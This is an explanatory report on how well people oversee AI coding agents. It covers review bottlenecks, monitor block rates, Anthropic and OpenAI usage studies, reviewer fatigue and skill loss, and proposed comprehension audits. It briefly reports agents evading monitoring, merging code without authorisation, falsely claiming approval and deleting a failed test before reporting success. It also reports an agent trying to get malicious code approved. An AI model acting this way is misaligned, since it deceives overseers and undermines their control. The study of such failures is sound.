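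Some of this volume is unnecessary. One interviewee found the same thousand lines in two places because the agent had left the old implementation in the code, and anyone reading it had to understand both versions. The interviewees all build software agents, and most work at large technology companies, so their experience may not be typical.

In practice, pull requests wait for people to review them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that pull requests from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. That figure presumably includes nights and weekends, which may account for much of the wait.

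Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But somebody has to review all of those lines, and if engineers read at the same speed and with the same care as before, eight times as much code takes eight times as long.

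Anthropic says human code review has become "a new bottleneck" and explains this with Amdahl's law, a principle from computing. When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't limit the overall pace. Suppose writing code takes 60% of the time needed for a change and review takes 40%. Writing eight times faster makes the whole process only about twice as fast, and even instant writing would make it 2.5 times as fast. A company in this position has a strong incentive to shorten review.

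The growth extends beyond Anthropic. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Those figures include commits by both people and agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub.

### When more agents need not mean less oversight

The formula treats C as fixed, but agents can raise it by freeing people from writing code. An engineer who used to write code for six hours a day and review it for two could now review for all eight, which quadruples C. That offsets a fourfold increase in the work to be reviewed, but it can happen only once, because the engineer then has no writing time left.

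Delegation also has to save time overall. By Bartolucci and Vivo's test, it does if the time spent on review, plus the expected time spent repairing missed errors, is less than the time needed to do the task by hand. In their example, errors slip through 15% of the time and the total is 51 minutes, compared with 60 by hand. If errors slipped through 25% of the time, the total would be 65 minutes, and people would be better off doing the work themselves.

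When the test is met, AI can bring an overloaded team back within its limits. On the same figures, a team with eleven hours of manual work for every ten hours available could do this by sending about 61% of its tasks through AI. But this assumes the number of tasks stays fixed, and teams tend to produce more code when it takes less effort. Saving nine minutes in every sixty leaves room for about 18% more tasks, and the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed describe volumes that grew far more than that.

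Another argument for agents is that they leave fuller logs than people do. The coding agent OpenHands, for instance, records delegation to sub-agents in the same history as all its other actions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* argues that people depend less on each agent's summary when they can retrieve an intact record whose claims can be checked.

Good search tools also make a day's review more useful. Suppose a search narrows the 5,500 actions to 250 that look important. In a day, the engineer can read all of those and a random sample of 50 others. If a problem affects 5% of the remaining actions, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one example. But the chance of finding a single bad action among them is only about 1%. Logs can therefore make up for a high share of unseen actions when faults recur or the team can reverse them, but they offer little protection against one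 irreversible command.

Automated checks on what agents do can also fail unnoticed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare platform that coding agents built for an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so it didn't count missing checks.

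Finally, most actions may not need a person's attention. On the Tuesday in the earlier example, only 20 of the 400 actions, or 5%, took place outside a sandbox. At that rate, eleven busy agents would take 275 such actions a day. The engineer, who can examine 300 actions a day, could examine all of them, though the other 95% of actions would go unseen.

In Ferris and Bonilla's case, agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review, while the operator approved each plan, tried out the result in staging and authorised every change to production. The agents had no access to production data. This is a single case, and it doesn't show that the arrangement reduced defects.

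Concentrating oversight on consequential actions works only if the sandbox also contains sub-agents. The sub-agents that deleted a home directory evidently had access to it. Reid and colleagues also point out that many actions that each seem reasonable can together cause harm, and a rule that picks out dangerous actions may not flag any of them.

There is still a limit on the number of agents, though it is higher. A twelfth agent would bring the total outside the sandbox to 300 actions a day, which would take all of the engineer's time, and the queue would grow without limit. Actions that affect production are likely to take more than a minute and a half each to examine. If they take five minutes, the engineer can examine only 96 a day, and 65% of the 275 go unseen. At that pace, one engineer can keep up with three agents.

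## How much do people still see?

The limit of three agents per engineer comes from assumptions about a hypothetical shop. Real organisations run far more agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work inside Anthropic at the same time, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, a Chinese news article on measurements Anthropic published that September. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic's online monitoring, which checks decisions as the agents work, blocked about one in 47,000 (0.002%) before they took effect.

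If a decision is roughly one action and the agents ran around the clock, each took about 45 actions an hour. That is a little slower than the busy agent in the earlier example, which took 500 in eight hours. People could have looked at only a small fraction of this work. If 3,000 employees had each examined 300 decisions a day for 22 working days and done nothing else, they would have covered about 2% of the total.

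There were far fewer blocked decisions, around 21,000 for the month or 700 a day. Three people could read all of them, but whether anyone did can't be determined from the block rate.

### What a block rate measures

Some checks run before an action and can prevent it, such as a permission prompt or a blocking monitor. Others run afterwards, such as an audit or a monitor that reads finished logs. Pull request review falls in between, because the agent's commands have already run but the code has not yet been merged into the main branch.

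Only checks that run before the agent acts count toward a block rate. Reviewing logs afterward may reveal something important, but it doesn't change the rate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. The model reads the agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both.

A block rate also differs from an error rate, as 杨 points out. In an invented example, two companies' agents each make 47 million decisions, and each company's monitor blocks 1,000 of them. At the first company, 900 of the blocked decisions are harmless and the monitor misses nothing harmful, so the agents made 100 harmful decisions. At the second, 600 of the blocked decisions are harmful and the monitor misses another 1,400, so the agents made 2,000. Both companies would report one block in 47,000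 decisions, even though the second company's agents made twenty times as many harmful ones.

Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret. The rate would roughly halve if agents took the same risky actions but doubled their total number of decisions by reading more harmless files. It would also fall if somebody made the monitor less strict, or if agents' behaviour became harder for the monitor to understand. There is some reason to worry about the last possibility, because Taylor and colleagues at AISI have tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in their pre-release tests of models, and their results indicate that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

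Estimates of misbehaviour can differ greatly from a block rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from agents used at Transluce, the research lab that ran the study. Agents evaded monitoring in severe ways in around 2% of sessions, and severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. Some merged pull requests into main without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. One deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted.

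If a session contains about 40 actions, which is typical for Claude Code, one severe session in 50 means one severe case per 2,000 actions for each behaviour. That is more than twenty times Anthropic's block rate of one in 47,000, so the block rate can't be used to estimate how often agents do something their users would object to. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic's monitors miss most problems, because the agents, users and definitions all differ, and a monitor that blocks actions would not normally stop a misleading summary.

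The figure also doesn't measure human review. Software does the blocking, so a company could report the same number even if its employees never opened a log.

### What it means for AI to lead

According to the September measurements, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. 杨 notes that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work Anthropic measured.

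These levels come from a scale by Epoch AI, a research group. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Bodkin and colleagues object that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve, so the 26% could include both work that people studied closely and work they approved with little or no review.

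Bodkin and colleagues also cite a scale of AI adoption from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. He places Anthropic on the third step, where people manage by exception and rely on automatic reviews and on control over the agents' inputs. On the fourth step, which he says the company is pushing towards, Claude starts most of the agents and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". What an employee sees then depends on what the system treats as an exception.

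Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Selsam added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is one person's account and may not be typical even of OpenAI, but a company's count of agents or blocked decisions would not reveal such a change.

### Review in open-source AI projects

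Outsiders can't easily inspect the records behind a company's figures, but open-source projects keep their code and much of their discussion public, so anyone can count who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues did this for leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, comparing changes in human review with evidence of AI use. The projects produced more code, and people wrote fewer review comments per line. The rate was far lower still for fleet accounts, which submit very large volumes of work from automated agents.

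Comments are better evidence of attention than approvals, because it is hard to write a specific remark about a line without having looked at it. But the number of comments per thousand lines can fall while reviewers do more work. If a project goes from 1,000 lines and ten comments a week to 3,000 lines and fifteen comments, its reviewers have written 50% more comments, but the rate has dropped from ten per thousand lines to five.

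There are other possible explanations. A reviewer who reads 500 lines and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. Agents may add long, repetitive test files that need little discussion, or fix the small mistakes that used to get most of the comments. Overstretched reviewers are probably a large part of the explanation, given how much the volume has grown, but comment counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

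Bodkin and colleagues also compared how often AI-assisted and other pull requests receive any human review. The gap disappears when they weight contributors so that the busiest accounts no longer dominate the result. In a hypothetical project, for example, people review 74% of ordinary pull requests, whoever submits them. Nine contributors each submit ten AI-assisted pull requests, and people review eight of each contributor's ten. A tenth contributor runs a fleet of agents and submits 410, of which people review 82. People therefore review about 31% of all the AI-assisted pull requests, but the average review rate across the ten contributors is 74%, the same as for ordinary pull requests.

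People reviewed 154 of the 500 AI-assisted pull requests, or 31%, which is far below the rate for ordinary ones. But if each contributor counts equally, the average rate is 74%, and there is no gap between AI-assisted and ordinary pull requests.

So AI assistance may not be why people skip reviews. A developer who uses an agent for a few changes can get as much attention from colleagues as one who doesn't, but reviews become scarce when one account submits hundreds. This is consistent with reviewers having time for only a fixed number of changes. The project's users still run all 500 changes, including the 346 that nobody reviewed. The weighted rate describes how a typical contributor is treated, so the unweighted rate is the better measure of how much of the code people reviewed.

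These results may not apply to companies. A company can require approval for every merge, which would raise the share of reviewed pull requests to 100% without making anybody read more carefully. Its engineers may also discuss changes in meetings or private messages rather than in public comments.

### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines supervision while the agent is working, whereas pull requests show what happens at the end. It uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions and from 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that Anthropic sampled from its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and Anthropic's researchers did not read the underlying sessions.

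People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so in more than 40% of sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They interrupt in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

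Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, automatic approval doesn't mean people have given up on oversight.

The rise in interruptions is evidence for that reading, since users have to be paying some attention to interrupt. But it doesn't show how closely they followed the 91% of turns they didn't interrupt. Interruptions also have many causes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had what they needed and wanted to continue alone.

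The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, including weekends. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust an agent from the beginning. If so, the difference between new and experienced users overstates how much any one person changes.

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so automatic approval reflected a choice. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so many people will use it without having chosen it. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The approval rate would likely also be high if nearly all requests were harmless, so it doesn't show by itself whether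 people read them.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest are not. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then declined somewhat. Anthropic says more capable models don't fully explain the increase, because it was smooth across model releases.

The agent also determines part of what people see. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, and about 11% of its stops are requests for approval or confirmation. These questions usefully draw people's attention to points where the agent is unsure, but they offer no protection when it is confidently wrong.

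The API data cover many more kinds of agents, and software engineering accounts for about half of the tool calls. Humans have some form of involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appear to have a human in the loop "in some way", and 0.8% appear irreversible.

If the 0.8% rate held for the shop's eleven busy agents, 44 of their 5,500 daily actions would be irreversible. The engineer could examine those in about an hour at a minute and a half each, or in under four hours at five minutes each. So it seems feasible for a person to see every irreversible action, provided the system can identify them beforehand.

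Claude estimated both API percentages from single calls rather than whole sessions. Anthropic can't see what else its customers have built, so a person may review the work at a later stage that doesn't appear in the data. Some of the actions may also be simulations.

### Who decides, and how much there is to read

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

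On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. These figures measure who made the decisions, not how much of the work people saw. A user could let Claude choose every command and still read them all, or write a detailed plan and never check whether Claude followed it.

The study does show how much there would be to read. In a typical session the user sends about four prompts, and each leads to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, reading that output would take ten minutes. Because some turns are very long, the average output is surely well above the median, so the ten-minute figure can't be compared directly with the median turn length of 45 seconds. Even so, an agent can easily write faster than its user reads.

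Expert users get the most to read. A prompt from someone Anthropic rates as an expert in the task leads the agent to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts are presumably also the most likely to notice a mistake. Sessions by novices met the study's strictest standard of success less often, at 15% compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

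The work has moved closer to production. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it, for example) rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A missed error can cause problems sooner in a deployment than in a draft that still has to pass review.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which an agent runs without exchanging messages with a person. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of agent activity. The Claude Code figures in the February study are also for interactive sessions. Both studies therefore describe the work a person is most likely to be watching, and average oversight across all coding agents is probably lower.

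### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

For each eight-hour human workday, agents run for almost 25 hours. A researcher who watched one agent at a time all day could follow about a third of that, and one who watched for two hours a day could follow 8%. Agents often wait for tests or experiments to finish, so a person wouldn't need to watch every minute. Reading the log of an hour's work also takes much less than an hour.

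The ratio is also an average across people whose use of agents varies widely. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth use more than $7,000. More researchers now run four or more agents at once, including sub-agents. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organisation, including managers, and the figures cover most but not all use of agents.

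As with Claude Code, people still seem to do the planning when they work with OpenAI's agents, since high-level planning makes up very little of the text those agents produce. This evidence is limited, because an agent can make an important decision in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to carry it out.

OpenAI also reports that researchers post less in one of the main channels where they used to ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a bottleneck that agents have removed, which is fair. But when a researcher asks a colleague why an experiment keeps failing, the colleague also gets a look at the experiment, and that second look disappears if agents answer the question. Nobody had listed it as a checkpoint, so no measure of review would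 capture its loss.

### The number nobody publishes

The sources agree that people keep control of goals and plans, agents carry out more of the steps, and output per person is growing. They also agree that harder work still needs people. Users interrupt Claude Code more on complex tasks, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involved an intervention.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often per turn, but among Anthropic's own staff the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. These findings appear to contradict each other because they use different units. As the tools improved over those months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct. Neither figure measures how closely people were watching.

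The other measurements can't be combined into an overall figure either, and each can move for reasons unrelated to how much people examine.

| Measurement | What it counts | What could change it while people examine just as much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's block rate | Decisions that software stopped | A stricter monitor |
| Bodkin and colleagues' comment rate | Written remarks per line of code | Longer generated files |
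| Anthropic's interruption rate | Turns that a user cut short | Agents that get stuck less often |
| Anthropic's decision shares | Who made each choice | More detailed prompts |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | Time that agents spend running | Slower tests |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes review coverage for its own agents, the share of actions that a person examined before they took effect. It can't be calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' public records either, because they begin when an agent submits its code. The closest published figure is the 73% of API calls with some apparent human involvement. Treating that as review coverage would be very optimistic, because a person can be involved in a task without examining a particular call. The figure also describes customers' agents in early 2026, not the tens of thousands that now run inside Anthropic.

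A company could estimate coverage from a random sample of actions, without watching everything its employees do. For each of 1,000 actions, it could check the records for whether anyone opened it before it took effect, and for how long. A sample of that size would give the share of actions opened to within about three percentage points, even if there were billions of actions. Irreversible actions and changes to production would need a separate sample, because at the rate Anthropic found, only about eight of the 1,000 would be irreversible. The result would be an upper limit on how much people read, since they can open a record without reading it. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor metrics like the ones it published in September, and they would be well placed to draw the sample.

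## How much do human reviewers catch?

A reviewer can open a change and still miss what is wrong with it. On the Tuesday in the earlier example, the shop's engineer read five pull requests and caught four of the six defects now known to be in them, a catch rate of 67%. The catch rate of real reviewers is difficult to measure because somebody has to know which defects they missed.

Several studies from 2026 examine how developers review agents' work and how well they understand AI-written code. The studies don't provide catch rates, which are harder to observe, but they help explain how a person can approve a change and miss its defects. There is also older evidence that review matters. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. They also cite 2013 research that found reviewers'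 main difficulty was understanding the change.

### Why people approve what they haven't examined

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them when there are many. In TechTarget's interview *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, security chief of the financial technology company Infineo, says his company's agents can produce dozens of pull requests a day that need human approval. He expects someone will eventually approve a batch just to get it done. He says perhaps 99% of what reviewers see from an AI is fine, so they get used to approving and miss the request they should question.

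If one change in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99 times out of 100. If reading a pull request properly takes 15 minutes, even a reviewer who never misses anything needs about 25 hours of reading to find one bad change. If agents improve until only one change in a thousand is bad, finding one takes about 250 hours. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues for this reason that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

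Some work is also too long for reviewers to read. Passi and Singh describe how researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to check how the agents reached their answer.

Overtrust can lead to the same result even when reviewers have time to read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. It also cites an audit of 200 applications that people had built mainly by describing what they wanted in plain language. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, but this is weak evidence about reviewers because people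 who build software this way may not inspect the code at all.

An agent may also try to persuade the reviewer. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one tried and failed to get a person to approve malicious code. Garcia thinks overwhelmed reviewers are the bigger threat to ordinary organisations.

### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents for work several times a week, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers identified four kinds of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts.

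Developers first set limits in advance. One keeps a list of things the agent must never delete, and another keeps refining a file of standing instructions. Others just use the default settings. Developers then plan the task with the agent. They draft and correct a plan, split the work into small pieces that they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves. They find it hard to judge how much detail to give, because an agent may need things spelled out that would be obvious to a colleague.

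Most participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watch the agent while it works. They might glance at the log, or suspect a problem because a run is taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway is unreliable, so one developer usually stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again. The researchers suspect that people don't watch because they assign small tasks that finish quickly. If so, the habit may not suit the much longer runs that are common now.

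The developers talked most about reviewing the finished work. One reads and approves every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on knowing exactly how the code behaves. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Agent-written code can be hard to follow, and one participant spent quite a while deciphering it just to change a font size. Fixes require more reading, because an agent that corrects one problem may change something else. If a 500-line change goes through three rounds of fixes and the reviewer rereads it all each time, they read 2,000 lines in total, including the first review.

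To cope with this, participants rely on four rules of thumb. The second column gives examples of what each could miss.

| Rule of thumb | What the reviewer could miss |
|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan describes | A step the agent skipped or added |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | A case the tests leave out |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | An error that looks normal |
| The agent is probably right about unfamiliar things | A mistake that only a specialist would recognise |

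One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said. Review coverage was 100%, but the participant would probably have missed any error that takes experience with Go to recognise.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can examine everything a fast agent does. That seems fair, but they didn't measure how many defects each rule lets through, so it isn't clear which are safe to rely on.

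### Right answers from the wrong method

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two studies are not fully independent. Like software teams, the lab's researchers have to judge work they didn't do, and some of the findings show how the rules of thumb fail.

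In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they audited how the agent had reached its answer. With different flies, the same code could have produced a badly wrong result.

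A quick look can catch errors if the reviewer knows what to look for. To check an analysis of how flies walk, the lead researcher plots the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something is wrong. But the plot doesn't reveal every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs, and the plot still looks plausible.

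The team also debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions, which Passi and Singh call steering. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Detailed instructions also require a user who knows the method and has time to describe it, which reduces the benefit of delegating.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can step in effectively only if they know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. In the products they observed, builders put more effort into ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, than into helping users understand what the agent had done. The person who clicks "approve" may then take the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to give overseers time, training and the authority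 to halt an agent.

### Does using AI weaken the skills that review requires?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make it harder to oversee, partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. For a code reviewer, those skills include reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Two experiments from 2026 tested related abilities.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI assistant. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that helps programs do several things at once. The assistant was a chatbot that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading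 code and the library's concepts.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who worked without AI did better than about 77% of those who had it. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are probably the closest to a reviewer's job. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

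People's scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations or asking only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied on the AI to write or debug the code, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. But each pattern included only about four people, and they chose how to work, so the engaged ones may have been better learners to begin with.

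*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced with an agent. In the study, 54 computer science students built a game similar to tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited the code directly and showed each edit for approval. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot. They did not know about either test in advance.

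The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored over 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions about their code. They did about as well as the others when adding features. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users had better code to build on but understood it less, and these two effects cancelled out. Among students whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

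The agent users were worse at recognising what was in their code and what it was for, but there was no clear difference on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. Such a user might notice a fault on the screen but have trouble finding its cause.

The students also differed in how they reviewed the agent's edits. Some used more than one method, so the groups in this table overlap.

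| How users handled edits | Users | Average score on code questions | Average score on earlier skills quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued prompting, which accepted edits automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected or rewrote edits | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

In this experiment, users who reviewed each file showed better understanding, but they also started with more skill. Even they scored below the average of the group that wrote its own code, so careful review did not fully replace what people learned by writing.

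With the agent, weaker students produced code as accurate as that of stronger ones, so a manager could not tell from the finished work who understood it. But students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores reasonably well, so asking reviewers how well they understand a change might be informative, as long as they have no reason to exaggerate.

Neither experiment directly tests Bainbridge's claim that existing skills fade. Each took place in a single sitting and showed people learning less about something new, so neither shows whether experienced engineers get worse over several years. The tools were also older and weaker than today's. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but its user then has fewer reasons to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into errors and had to resolve them.

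### Does the important control come earlier?

An experienced developer could object that developers exercise control by deciding what the agent should build, correcting its plan, breaking up the work and specifying the tests, rather than by reading its code. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants found checking every step too slow, and now settles the requirements, technical design and full implementation plan before the agent writes any code. Another argued that nobody would have to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product needs.

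Catch rates in review understate how many defects this kind of oversight stops. Suppose an agent with vague instructions would introduce 20 defects into the shop's address form. A careful plan prevents 12 of them, and tests catch another four. The reviewer then finds one of the remaining four, a catch rate of 25%, but the whole process has stopped 17 of the 20, or 85%.

But the remaining defects are the ones that neither the plan nor the tests cover. If the engineer doesn't know that the courier's system reads addresses in the old format, the plan won't mention it and the tests won't check it, but a colleague who reads the change might know. Developers also often have agents write the tests, and an agent that has misunderstood the task can write tests that its faulty code passes.

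Early control also depends on people doing the early work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, 25 of the 27 agent users pasted requirements from the task description into their prompts at least once. The nine who turned requirements into specific instructions about the code averaged 74% on questions about it, compared with 65% for the others. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits the idea that planning helps people understand the result. The objection is convincing for developers who write detailed plans and check the tests themselves, but much less so for those who use default settings and approve whatever passes.

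### Testing the people instead of the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies developing the most advanced AI. These audits suit either way of working because they test what people understand, regardless of how they came to understand it.

Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a new component, which might include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. They study the code and its history without telling the team, then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice to cram. As in a thesis defence, the team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers.

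The auditors grade five areas. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behavior and the process they followed, and have good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. They don't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. At least one person must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. The auditors grade what the team understood when they approved the work, not what they learned for the audit.

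The possible grades are a pass, a conditional pass and a failure. A conditional pass means there is a gap in a less critical area, which the team must close by a deadline. A single critical gap causes a failure. The team then has to stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. These restrictions stay in place during an appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release software and has to roll back the affected releases.

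Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built a system that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens if a run stops early. The leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking, but the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened, so the team fails.

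In the second case, an engineer got a strange result, reran the test, never found the cause and can't fully justify discarding the first run. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer knows what happened and what remains unresolved. Teams fail the audit for not understanding their work rather than for errors of judgement.

### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's work. Let p be the share of contributions that would fail and n the number of audits. If the auditors choose at random, each audit has a 1 − p chance of a pass. If the results are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

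*Chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. Finding rarer failures takes many more audits.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
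| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

These figures also assume that auditors recognise every team that lacks understanding. If they recognised only 80% of such teams, the effective rate would fall from 25% to 20%, and the chance of finding a failure in 17 audits would drop only slightly, to just under 98%. A clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if 16% of all contributions would fail, there would be about a 5% chance of 17 passes in a row.

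Seventeen audits a quarter can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss one team that doesn't understand a critical system. Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as falling rates of review comments.

### Objections to comprehension audits

Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues propose outside oversight of the auditors and, in the strongest version, mandatory audits by a firm the company doesn't choose. They acknowledge that few organisations have the expertise and that those that do mostly rely on AI companies' voluntary cooperation, which puts their independence in doubt. Competition could also push companies to weaken the audits, and the best remedy they offer for this is also a requirement that applies to every company.

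A team might try to memorise answers. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions like the one about unfinished runs.

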